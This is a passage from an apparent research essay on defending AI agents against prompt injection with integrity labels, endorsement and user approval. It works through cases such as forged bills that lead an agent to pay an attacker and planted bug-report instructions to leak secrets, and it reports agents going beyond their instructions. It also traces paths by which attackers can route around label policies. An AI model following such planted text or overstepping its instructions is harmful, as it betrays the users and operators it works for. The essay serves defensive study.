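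Their own system, COBRA, reduced the success rate to zero and kept 97% of the two-model agent's performance on ordinary tasks. Before the agent sees any untrusted data, COBRA attaches limits to each branch, such as which websites it may contact and which values it may put in a form. Separate software then checks every outgoing request against those limits. A "yes" can still start the payment branch, but that branch can pay only the accounts and amounts the plan allows.

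Zingrillo and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the harmful action violates the limits on the current branch, which COBRA is designed to enforce. The zero therefore leaves out attacks that persuade the agent to take a permitted branch at the wrong time but stay within its limits, such as paying the right supplier early. The result is good evidence that limits on actions can be enforced, and these limits reduce the harm h(v) of the worst answer, but the attacker may still choose the answer.

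Limits on single values can also miss a bad combination. *PerMIT* endorses each value for a particular tool and deliberately adds no check when a program later combines endorsed values. An agent could combine a real account number from one supplier's bill with the amount from another's, and the payment would be wrong even though both values were endorsed for payments.

### Typed answers that depend on judgment

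A type restricts the form of an answer but not how the model arrives at it. Suppose the paper-review agent described by Qu and colleagues has to return a whole number from 1 to 10, and the planted claim about leading experts raises a paper's score from 5 to 8. Both scores are valid, so constrained decoding would block neither. Allowing only "accept" or "reject" reduces the answer to one bit, but changing that bit still reverses the entire decision.

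This violates judgment integrity, the requirement that irrelevant additions to the data leave the agent's decision unchanged. Qu and colleagues explain why this requirement is harder to enforce than rules about tool calls. Software can prevent untrusted data from influencing the choice of tool, but a reviewer has to read the paper under review because it is the evidence. A shopping agent that judges a product by its reviews likewise has to read them. Training a model to ignore planted instructions helps, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the model's judgment.

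Qu and colleagues accept that judgment integrity is harder to formalise than their other properties, and they present the full set as an ideal that current systems can't meet. Typed answers make judgment integrity easier to test, because a developer can run the agent with and without a set of planted additions and count how often the score changes. This is much simpler than comparing two free-text reviews. But the count covers only the additions tested, and an attacker can keep looking for others.

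Endorsement is easier to justify when code can check the answer against something the attacker doesn't control. If a model reports that an invoice number is 4471, a program can look for 4471 among the company's own orders. But if the model reports that the invoice "looks genuine", the program has only the model's judgment of a document the attacker wrote.

### Randori and the file-directed payment

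Garby and colleagues tested Randori, the agent that may endorse data from a file, on 16 banking tasks and paired each task with nine attacks. They ran each task alone and each task-attack pair three times with each of three models, and repeated the tests without endorsement for two of the models. The table gives results for the runs without an attack, with 95% margins of error in percentage points.

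| Model | Completed without endorsement | Completed with endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-plus | 30 of 48 (62.5% ± 24.2) | 36 of 48 (75.0% ± 20.0) |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 (54.2% ± 23.3) | 31 of 48 (64.6% ± 22.0) |

The intervals overlap heavily, so these figures alone can't establish the size of the gain. But the three tasks that are impossible without endorsement account for nine of each model's 48 runs, and gains of six and five runs are consistent with that. Two of the three are also difficult with endorsement, which would keep the gain below nine.

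The overall rate of two successes in 1,296 attacked runs understates the risk, because an attack was feasible in only 47 of the 144 pairs. Those pairs account for 423 runs across the three models, so the success rate there was about 0.5%. Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5 each resisted all 141 of their feasible attacks, but those attacks cover only 47 distinct pairs, so the 95% interval for each model's true rate of resistance goes down to 92.4%.

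In both successful attacks, the attacker replaced the contents of a file that directed a payment, and GPT-5.2 paid the attacker. Removing endorsement blocks the genuine bill as well as the forged one.

Garby and colleagues call such cases the semantic limit of information-flow defences, because the right and wrong payments differ in what the text means. The genuine bill and the forged one come from the same file, so they have the same label, and both contain an account number and an amount, so they have the same types. A policy that looks only at labels and types has to allow both or refuse both. Choosing between them requires some other way to tell that one request is suspicious.

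Garby and colleagues argue that this limit is general because four independent systems were left with the same few successful attacks. Their own account only partly supports this. CaMeL's designers did report the same file-directed payment, which they placed outside the attacks they meant to stop. But in the other shared case, found in CaMeL, FIDES and a system called TACIT, agents quote hotel reviews word for word, which AgentDojo's automatic scoring counts as a successful attack. That is a problem with the benchmark's scoring and has little to do with forged bills. The argument from identical labels is better evidence of a general limit than the overlap among the four systems.

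The limit also depends on how detailed the labels are. Randori gives everything in a file the same untrusted label. If the file store recorded who last changed the file, a policy could accept the supplier's text and reject the attacker's replacement. Costa and colleagues describe such labels, which list everyone who could have written a piece of data. These labels would stop this attack, but not a false bill from the supplier or from a thief who had taken over the supplier's account.

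Randori does not test the case for short typed answers either. Garby and colleagues note that it endorsed account numbers and amounts, which could be almost anything, so the limit of log₂ n bits for a choice among n options never applied. The version of endorse that accepts only values from a fixed list would have refused these values. In their view, the user's instruction to pay the bill in the file justified trusting the values.

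A designer could replace the account number with a short typed answer by having the model choose from the user's saved payees. With 16 saved payees, the choice carries at most 4 bits, and a thief's account won't be on the list unless somebody has already saved it. The agent could pay the regular bills, but it couldn't pay a new supplier until somebody saved the supplier's account.

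## User approval as endorsement

In an AI agent, the user is often the one who upgrades untrusted data to trusted. Suppose an agent reads a bill from a new supplier and proposes to pay $900 to the account number in the file. The software can't tell whether the bill is genuine, so it shows the payment to the user for approval. The account number came from an untrusted file, but the policy treats it as trusted once the user clicks to approve. The click is therefore an endorsement, and the user is the trusted upgrader, like the LOMAC administrators who checked a download by hand before moving it into the system files.

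A user can draw on evidence that no parser has. They may remember that the company never ordered from this supplier, or phone the supplier and ask. But approval raises the label even if the user clicks without reading.

### One value for one tool

PerMIT, the design for agent memory, relies on confirmations of this kind. Until the user approves a piece of outside text, the planner has only a handle for it, like a variable name in FIDES. Before a tool uses the handle, the software looks up the text and shows it to the user.

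In an example from *PerMIT*, a user asks the agent to email a dentist's phone number to the user's sister. In an earlier session, the agent saved a web page about the dentist where an attacker had planted an instruction to forward the user's files. The agent searches its memory and uses a handle to the result as the body of the email. The confirmation screen shows the exact text, the tool, the user's request and a note that the text came from a tool and is untrusted. If the search picked up the planted instruction, the user can refuse. If it found the phone number, the user accepts, and PerMIT stores a new trusted copy for use with the email tool. The agent may email that number again without asking, but must ask before using it with another sensitive tool.

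The first of PerMIT's two theorems says that whenever a sensitive tool t runs with an argument v,

v ∈ Typed or (v, t) ∈ Approved,

where Typed contains the values the user typed and Approved contains the pairs of value and tool that the user accepted. A computer has checked the proof, which covers any agent and any planted text. But the proof assumes that a user who accepts a value really intends that exact value for that tool. If the user clicks without reading, the assumption is false, and the theorem guarantees only that somebody clicked.

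The second theorem compares two runs with the same typed input and the same random choices but different untrusted data. If the confirmation screens and the user's decisions are identical in both, the agent behaves identically too. An attacker can therefore influence the agent only by changing something on the screen or the decision that follows it. After an attack, an investigator knows to check the screens and decisions, but an attack shown on the screen can still do harm.

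PerMIT treats pasted text as untrusted and typed text as trusted, so a user who retypes an account number from a stranger's email endorses the number without seeing a confirmation screen. PerMIT acknowledges that what people see can affect what they type, and its log records what the screens displayed.

### What the screen leaves out

On the dentist screen, the user can see that the text is a phone number, not an instruction, and that it came from outside. But the user can't tell from the screen whether the number belongs to the dentist. If an attacker changes one digit on the web page, the altered number looks just as convincing.

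The user also can't see what the agent will do with the value later. An approval doesn't expire and isn't tied to a task or purpose, so an address that the user approved for one message can become the recipient of another. TMA-NM, a different memory design that PerMIT's designers discuss, limits each approval to a single concrete action. That closes the gap, but users have to answer more prompts.

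PerMIT stores approvals but not refusals. If the user rejects a value, the agent can ask about it again at the next step, with no limit on how often. When a request covers a batch of values, the user can reject a bad item only by rejecting the whole batch. PerMIT concedes that a user who has seen every item may not have reviewed each one.

The experiments used a simulated user who always decides correctly, and language models, in place of real people. No attack succeeded when a model decided, but this is weak evidence that the models judged well, because attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time even when the software accepted every request. In the main tests, the models also rejected between 8% and 32% of harmless requests.

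### Windows Vista's prompts

Microsoft had already learned how people respond to frequent confirmations from User Account Control, introduced with Windows Vista. It asked an administrator to approve any program that needed full control of the computer. Each approval raised the program's integrity label from medium to high.

Fathi, who ran development of the core of Windows, reported in *User Account Control* that home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of these prompts in Vista and 91% after its first service pack. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. Fathi was concerned that people were responding out of habit because there were so many prompts.

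In Vista's first months, half of all sessions included at least one approval prompt. Windows itself caused about 40% of the prompts, and downloading a program often produced two in a row. The share of sessions with a prompt later fell to a third, partly because the prompts, even where users ignored them, put pressure on software makers to stop demanding administrator rights they didn't need. The number of programs and tasks that triggered prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149 by August 2008.

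For Windows 7, Microsoft cut the number of prompts further. According to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, the new default prompted when programs tried to change the computer, but not when the user changed Windows settings. Microsoft's *What's New in User Account Control* lists prompts that were merged, including those for file operations and for installers run from Internet Explorer. Computerworld reported that a Microsoft executive promised users would see prompts about a third less often. Microsoft also redesigned the prompts to show where a file came from and to highlight verified publishers. In tests of the new designs, 83% of participants could say why the prompt had appeared. People need to understand a prompt to judge it well, but these tests did not measure whether they refused the dangerous ones.

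### How often people approve an agent's requests

Approval rates for coding agents are even higher. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%.

High approval rates don't prove that people are careless. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they don't approve everything they are shown. A better measure is how often people reject the requests they should reject.

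Anthropic measured this with 1,053 paid testers, who used the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier, a model that decides whether an action may go ahead. The published totals imply the following breakdown.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
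| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers would have stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They also got worse as a session went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no projects at risk. People working on their own code may be more careful. But low stakes alone don't easily explain a drop from 17% to 5% within the same kind of session, while approval fatigue predicts such a drop.

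An approval is evidence of safety only if people approve safe requests more often than dangerous ones. By Bayes' rule,

odds of danger after approval = odds before × P(approve | dangerous) / P(approve | safe).

The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Even if they had approved every safe command, dangerous commands would have been 86.4% as likely to be approved as safe ones. At those rates, if one request in 100 is dangerous, about one approved request in 116 is dangerous. A policy that treats those approvals as endorsements raises the trust label on very little evidence.

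### What replaced the prompts

Many users had stopped answering prompts before Anthropic changed the product. Anthropic found that 62% of users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Others wrote allow-lists, rules that approve a kind of command in advance. A rule that allows a harmless formatting tool is a narrow endorsement, but one that allows any Python program is practically unlimited because a Python program can run almost anything.

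A sandbox restricts which files and network connections the agent can reach. If the worst a command can do within those limits is acceptable, nobody needs to endorse it. But Anthropic says that each new capability needs configuring and that a task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for Claude Code on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit the current project without a check. Most other actions go to the classifier, which returns the decision to the user after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session. OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, Auto-review cut successful prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. No attack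 succeeded against Claude models with the classifier on, but that result is mostly due to the models, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded with no permission checks.

The classifier replaces the user as upgrader and makes its own mistakes. An early version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

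### The four tests applied to a person

Acceptable answers are hard to specify in advance because only the user knows which bills they mean to pay. The user has to decide what is acceptable and check for it at the same time, usually while thinking about something else.

A person can't meet the requirement that the attacker's data must not influence the check, because the person has to read some of that data. But the attacker has much less opportunity to mislead the person if the system shows the exact value, such as an account number, rather than a description of it. In a description, the attacker could claim that the finance director has already agreed.

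The agent's explanation is just as risky if the agent has read untrusted text, since it may repeat the attacker's claims in different words. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and all tool results from the classifier so that neither can influence its decision. An approval prompt shown to a person needs the same protection. But without this text, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a query result or made it up. An integrity label could show where the number came from without including the attacker's wording. PerMIT does something similar by putting facts confirmed by the software in a separate part of the screen from the source's own claims.

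Each upgrade is easy to mark and log when a person approves one value at a time. A click on "don't ask again" leaves a much poorer record, because it covers requests that nobody has seen yet.

Users check the property an action relies on for some approvals but not others. For a payment, they can do this by comparing the account number with last month's invoice. If a user instead approves the payment after seeing only ten digits and a familiar company name, the log entry looks the same as if they had made the comparison.

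### Asking less often

User approval is still the obvious way to complete tasks that strict labels block, such as paying a bill described in a file. CaMeL and PRUDENTIA, an agent that much of the FIDES team built on top of FIDES, can both ask the user to confirm. But *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, which describes PRUDENTIA, warns of confirmation fatigue, where frequent requests lead people to approve without thinking. The paper's solution is to use labels to decide which actions need approval.

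On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals per run of the whole benchmark. Asking only when an action broke the label policy cut this to 32.4, and FIDES's variables cut it to 18.8. PRUDENTIA, which tells the planner about the labels and policies, finished 59.1% of the tasks without asking, compared with 24.3% for the agent that always asked. The policy checks determine when the agent asks, so a planted instruction can't make it skip the question. These counts assume that a person would approve every request in a successful run, so they measure how often the agent interrupts the user, not how well the user judges the requests.

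PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of each action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once or approve ten tool calls. Endorsing the email once is less tiring, but it covers everything in the email. If an attacker has added an eleventh item, the user has to notice it before endorsing the email, because the agent won't ask again before acting on that item.

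PerMIT reduces the number of questions by letting users share approvals. In its standard setting, a shared memory entry becomes trusted for everyone once ten users have endorsed it for a tool. If the attacker controls two of those accounts and each honest user catches a bad entry with probability q, the chance that all eight honest users miss it is at most

(1 − q)⁸.

*PerMIT* illustrates its first route with q = 0.6, meaning each user catches 60% of bad entries, which limits the chance of a bad entry being approved to 0.07%. Adding a second route, in which a panel reviews disputed entries, raises the overall limit to 0.9%. In a simulated community of 120 users, sharing reduced the approvals required of each user by 38%. But if users caught only 13.6% of bad entries, the rate for Anthropic's testers, the limit would be 31% for the first route and close to 100% for the panel route. A bad entry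 convincing enough to fool one user is likely to fool the next, which lowers q for all of them.

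## Whether the operating-system record carries over to agents

The history of integrity labels in operating systems suggests how labelled agents will fare. Written as an argument, the prediction has four premises:

1. Strict integrity labels block work that users need.
2. Operators respond by adding exceptions, not by giving up the work.
3. The system is then only as trustworthy as its exceptions.
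4. An agent whose reading of untrusted data counts as trusted is one of these exceptions. It is weaker than a log daemon, because nobody can specify or verify what it will do.

If all four premises hold, labelled agents will end up like LOMAC, which had a sound rule but depended on a short list of exempt programs. In agents, the exempt programs would be language models. But the record covers only a few systems, and agents differ from Unix processes in ways that weaken some of the premises.

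### Avoiding blocked work

In most of the benchmark tests, agents completed fewer tasks under label policies, which is good evidence that these policies block needed work. However, many of the writes that Unix systems blocked after a program read something untrusted had little to do with what it had read. Agents have easier ways to avoid this problem.

A Unix process that had dropped to low integrity needed a restart to recover. An agent can instead keep a clean copy of its conversation. Garby and colleagues describe a program that sends the model detailed instructions for extracting British postcodes, then forks the conversation once for each of three addresses. A planted instruction in one address could spoil that address's postcode, but it would never enter the original conversation or the other two copies. LLMbda also has an operation called "clear" that empties a conversation.

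Unix processes can also fork copies of themselves, but LOMAC and UMIP had to run programs that other people had already written. An agent's developer controls the loop around the model and can add forking there once, for all tasks.

Labels on single values can also let an agent keep its write access after it reads untrusted data. *Language-Based Agent Control* describes an agent that compiles a bibliography, which may contain only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The developer defines a type for trusted entries, and only the function that fetches entries from DBLP can create values of that type. The function that writes to the bibliography accepts only those values. If the agent writes a program that adds an invented entry, the program fails its type check and never runs. Any sub-agent gets the same restriction or a tighter one. The agent can still search, look at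 the results, write more code in response, and sort or filter the entries. A low-water-mark process would have lost the right to write to the file after its first untrusted read. However, a planted instruction could still persuade the agent to choose the wrong papers from DBLP.

An agent can also plan before it reads. In Garby and colleagues' banking tests, a plan fixed in advance was enough to rule out the attack in 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, without any label that might block legitimate work. For example, an attack that steals money through the payment tool fails if the user asked only for a summary of recent transactions, because the plan contains no payment.

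That proportion describes one benchmark, and a real attacker would choose from the other 47 pairs. Even on those pairs, CaMeL with its policy checks off resisted 138 of 141 attempts with one model, though AgentDojo's fixed attacks are a weak test. The figure of 97 also depends on the plan limiting what the agent can do. Two attacks counted as impossible succeeded after CaMeL, again without policy checks, wrote a program that took its commands from a file. ELBA gives up this protection by letting the agent write new code after reading data. Garby and colleagues therefore count every pair as a feasible attack on such a system, whose safety depends entirely on its type checks.

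None of these techniques helps with a task such as paying a bill described in a file, so the first premise still holds for work in which a consequential action must depend on outside data. Such work was rare among AgentDojo's workspace tasks but much more common among its banking tasks.

### Exceptions in Microsoft's Agent Framework

The labelled systems that Microsoft and GitHub have released are still experimental or in preview, so there is little evidence yet about whether operators respond by making exceptions. The documentation does show which exceptions the designers expected people to need.

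Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (20 May 2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES, which developers have to switch on, for Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Its main example is an agent that sorts bug reports in a code repository. An attacker files a report about a failed build and adds a paragraph telling the agent to read a file of secrets and post the contents in a public comment. FIDES labels the report as untrusted when the agent reads it. The agent can still open the secret file, but doing so marks the conversation as private, and the tool for posting comments accepts only public conversations. FIDES would also have blocked an instruction to overwrite a file, because the developer set the file-writing tool to reject untrusted conversations.

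Microsoft has given conflicting accounts of what happens when a developer forgets to label a tool. In the release post, the tool's results count as trusted, and Microsoft asks developers whether they would prefer a stricter default. In Microsoft's documentation, an unlabelled result counts as untrusted, so forgetting a label causes an unnecessary block instead of a security hole. But the documentation also has a rule that a tool with no declared label passes on the combined label of its inputs. If that rule applied to a tool that fetches web pages, a page from an address the user had typed would count as trusted, whoever wrote the page. Developers should test how the framework treats an unlabelled tool before relying on the default.

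According to the documentation, the quarantined model's output is untrusted and goes back into a variable. Microsoft has therefore not made this model a trusted upgrader, but developers can loosen the rules in several ways.

| Setting | Default | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| `default_integrity` | Untrusted | Unlabelled tool results count as trusted |
| `source_integrity` | Not set | A tool's output gets a fixed label, whatever the labels of its inputs |
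| `allow_untrusted_tools` | No tools listed | The listed tools can run in an untrusted conversation |
| `approval_on_violation` | Off | The user can approve a call that breaks the policy |
| `enable_policy_enforcement` | On | The software tracks labels but blocks nothing |

The `source_integrity` setting comes closest to an endorse operation. Microsoft intends it for tools that bring in data, such as one that searches an outside service. But a developer who sets it to "trusted" on a summarising tool would make every summary trusted, including summaries of strangers' emails. A reviewer looking for endorsements could easily miss this setting because it looks like an ordinary description of the tool.

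Microsoft's example also enables `approval_on_violation`, so the user sees a prompt for each forbidden call in the bug-report attack and can approve it. The documentation recommends prompts for interactive use and testing, and blocks for production. This choice matters a great deal because Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts.

Microsoft also acknowledges label creep. Once untrusted text enters the main conversation, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer removes the text. One remedy under consideration is to let labels decay when the software compacts a conversation, usually by replacing older messages with something shorter. Removing the label is correct if compaction deletes the untrusted text and everything derived from it. But if compaction replaces the text with a model's summary, removing the label endorses that summary as trusted, and this would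 happen automatically in long conversations.

### GitHub's escape hatches

GitHub Agentic Workflows run agents on repository tasks such as sorting new issues (bug reports and requests). They entered public preview on 11 June 2026, according to KDnuggets' *Getting Started with GitHub Agentic Workflows*. Their integrity filter is closer to Biba's strict integrity than FIDES is, because it keeps low-integrity content away from the agent entirely.

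GitHub ranks content, from most to least trusted, as merged, approved, unapproved or none. Merged content is code that the project has accepted, approved content mostly comes from the project's own members, and unapproved content comes from outside contributors. Each workflow has a minimum level, and software removes anything below that level before the model sees it. The default minimum for a public repository is approved. Because the agent gets a shorter list of issues, nothing fails halfway through a job, but the agent can't tell that something is missing.

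GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes several "escape hatches". A developer can list people whose content always counts as approved. A maintainer can approve a single issue by adding a particular label or, if the project has turned the feature on, by reacting with a thumbs-up or a heart.

A thumbs-up is an endorsement that takes very little effort. People use it to agree with a comment or thank its author, and neither means that the comment is safe for an agent to read. GitHub limits the risk by counting only reactions from people at the approved level or above, unless the project changes that setting. A thumbs-down from one of these people also overrides a thumbs-up.

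If the filter blocks content that a workflow needs, GitHub's *Example* advises adjusting the minimum level, adding the author to the trusted list, or using an approval label. These remedies fit the premise well, though an approval label covers only one issue, while an entry in the trusted list covers everything that person writes. An organisation can also add to these lists for all its workflows at once.

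The broadest exception is GitHub's default for private repositories, which applies no minimum and counts everything in them as approved. The labels that Microsoft and GitHub worked on together for GitHub's tool server similarly mark content from private repositories as trusted. This is reasonable if employees write all the content themselves, but they also paste in customers' emails, error logs and text from web pages, which then count as trusted although nobody decided to endorse them.

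These designs don't prove that operators will keep adding exceptions, because operators may not use the exceptions a product offers. The closest evidence about behaviour is that most Claude Code users had turned off at least some permission prompts.

### Trust hints in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents use tools from several companies, and the people who run an agent may know little about where a tool's results come from. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common interface for describing and calling such tools. In a March post, the MCP project (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes four hints that a tool's server can supply: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. If a server omits a hint, the client (the application that runs the agent) should assume the riskier answer.

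None of the hints is an integrity label for data. The closest is the one about the outside world, which warns a client that the results may contain untrusted text. Engineers at GitHub and OpenAI have proposed labels for trust and sensitivity after finding gaps while using the Model Context Protocol in production. Their proposal, SEP-1913, was a draft in March 2026, and in late November it was still not on the project's list of accepted and final proposals.

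Microsoft has built a temporary solution that carries labels in a general metadata field. GitHub's command-line agent can use these labels if the user turns on an experimental feature, but it has policies for only some tools.

Even with standard labels, clients would still have to decide whose labels to believe. When the project was designing the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. The specification now tells clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. According to the project, however, most clients treat a server as trusted once it is installed, so they then accept everything it claims about itself. Biba's protection also depended on whoever assigned the labels, but those people were administrators, whereas here they may include the developer of a malicious tool.

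Another way to get labels, which Microsoft suggests, is to infer them from the existing hints and mark the results of every tool that deals with the outside world as untrusted. This is safe when a server supplies no hints, because the client then assumes that its tools do deal with the outside world. But a dishonest server could avoid the untrusted label by declaring that its tool never does.

The project also reports that developers of autonomous agents tend to regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead, a response to blocked work that the argument leaves out. Large companies, it reports, want more hints than the protocol has. A developer who chooses a sandbox may have no integrity policy to add exceptions to.

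### Exceptions that an attacker can reach

The third premise is too sweeping, because an exception does harm only if an attacker's data can reach it and its output can reach a consequential action. LOMAC's lup could copy any download into the system files, but an ordinary user couldn't use it to do so. A more accurate premise is that a system is only as trustworthy as the weakest exception on a path from an attacker to a consequential action.

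GitHub's design depends on blocking such paths. Its recommended triage agent, Repo Assist, has a lower minimum than usual so that it can read issues from outside contributors. But it can take only the actions its workflow declares, such as attaching labels and posting comments, and software rejects everything else. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) states the principle as "stage and vet all writes". A contributor who takes over Repo Assist can mislabel issues but can't make it edit the code.

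But the path may continue through another agent. GitHub describes Repo Assist as a gate for the agents that do modify code. Suppose one of those agents reads only approved content, and its workflow accepts the label "triaged" as approval, as in one of GitHub Next's examples. GitHub Next expects a maintainer to attach that label, but GitHub's documented rule checks only whether the issue has it. A triage agent with permission to attach the label could therefore approve an outsider's issue for the agent that edits code.

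Comments could create a similar path. GitHub treats content from certain bots, including its github-actions account, as approved. If a triage agent used that account to post a summary of an outsider's issue, another agent might receive the summary as approved text. Someone who reviewed the two agents' workflows separately might find nothing wrong with either.

A new tool can also complete a path. The MCP project cites a demonstration in which researchers planted an instruction in the description of a calendar event. The agent could both read the calendar and run code on the user's machine, so the instruction could do damage. The project concludes that risk depends on the whole session, since users often combine tools from several servers. Administrators would therefore need to check the paths again whenever somebody installs a tool, much as Jaeger and colleagues had to repeat their SELinux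 analysis each time they trusted another program.

### A model compared with a log daemon

The fourth premise applies only where software treats an agent's reading as trusted, which neither FIDES nor Santos-Grueiro's design does. But a developer can still raise the label, and then it matters whether a model is a worse upgrader than syslogd.

A programmer can specify a log daemon's job in one sentence: add each message to the end of a file and never treat its contents as a command. Others can check the code against that sentence, and a bug fix works for every later message. Nobody can specify a good summary as precisely, or repair a model so that it never makes a certain kind of mistake again.

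The old exceptions were less secure in practice than this comparison implies. Fraser and Li and colleagues all exempted programs without verifying them. An attack on a bug in sshd might also work every time, while a prompt injection may fail on most attempts. LOMAC's pump is a better comparison for an agent that pays bills from a file, because pump took network settings from an outside server, and a hostile server could misuse it without exploiting a bug.

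Current models resist most prompt injections. Without extra checks, the attacks in Trajectory Labs' test succeeded 0.09% of the time against Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol has one-sixth as many prompt-injection failures as a production model from four months earlier. These figures measure how often attacks on agents succeed, not whether an agent's summary of a hostile document can be trusted.

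A low attack success rate also isn't a guarantee, for the same reason that a label tracker's 1% miss rate wasn't: an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 19.03% success rate would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts. At 0.09%, that would take 770 attempts, which is a lot of email for one person but not for a large company. When the rate is small, cutting it to a sixth means the attacker needs about six times as many attempts, which is easy to automate. Real attempts aren't independent. A model that resists a message once will probably resist it again, but the attacker can also learn from failures and rewrite the message.

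A rate measured with one set of attacks may be a poor guide to the rate with another. Shim and colleagues studied assistants that hold private information, including one whose prompt set out a strict sequence of identity and consent checks. Attacks from the study that had produced this defence obtained 1.9% to 3.0% of the protected items. Shim and colleagues then found requests for information that the assistant didn't recognise as such. In one example, an attacker shares a page of notes with one section filled in and another left blank for the assistant to complete. The new attacks obtained 43.8% to 75.6% of the items. They leaked secrets instead of raising integrity labels, but in both cases the defence relies on a model to judge text that an attacker wrote.

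Shim and colleagues' own defence, FlowSeal, puts the check in software that intercepts everything the assistant writes or shares. Across their tests, it limited leakage to between 0% and 3.3%, and the assistant completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. The defence was designed to keep security decisions away from the model, but ordinary code can't tell whether a paraphrase reveals a secret, so FlowSeal uses a separate model to compare the assistant's proposed output with the protected records. The designers narrowed this exception by making the software call the separate model whenever a comparison is necessary and by hiding the assistant's conversation from that model.

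By contrast, if an agent's program contains no endorsements, Garby and colleagues' guarantee holds even when an attacker controls the planner completely, because the program can't do anything that the checks on its tools forbid. Developers still have to label the sources correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. Once a program endorses untrusted data, those checks no longer protect against that data, which is how the two successful attacks on Randori got through.

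### What to count

If the argument is right, agents should gain more endorsement points and broader exemptions the longer people use them. Operators who start by approving single issues would go on to trust whole accounts, then lower the minimum level or turn enforcement off. Successful attacks would mostly go through these exceptions instead of defeating the label rules.

GitHub's workflows are a good place to check because many of their settings are in files whose history records every change. A researcher could follow a sample of public repositories and count how often people lower a workflow's minimum level, extend its trusted list or add an approval label, and how often they reverse such changes. Lists that an organisation keeps centrally would not appear in those files. GitHub also logs every item the filter removes, but its documented log events don't cover items admitted through an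 exception.

The most useful figures for Microsoft's framework would be how many deployments keep enforcement on, how often a policy blocks a call, and how many tools have a label that overrides their inputs' labels. FIDES logs blocked calls and approvals, but neither Microsoft's nor GitHub's documentation gives totals across users. The MCP project reports that about 17% of users turn on GitHub's read-only mode. That mode limits what an agent can change, so the figure doesn't measure how people treat integrity labels.

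Counting an agent's endorsement points would not be enough to judge its safety. An agent with 20 endorsements, each limited to one typed value and one purpose, may be safer than an agent with a single trusted summariser. A researcher would also have to record who can reach each endorsement point and what its output can trigger.

Comparing exceptions across kinds of agents would test the argument better than counting them in total. Strict integrity lasted longest in operating systems where little information had to move from low to high integrity, such as those that protected their own system files. GitHub Next recommends the merged level for agents that review or refactor code, which can do much of their work from code that maintainers have already accepted. Those agents should need few exceptions, while agents that handle outside requests or pay bills should need many. If the second group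 also keeps strict labels with few exceptions after several years of heavy use, the operating-system record was a poor guide to agents.
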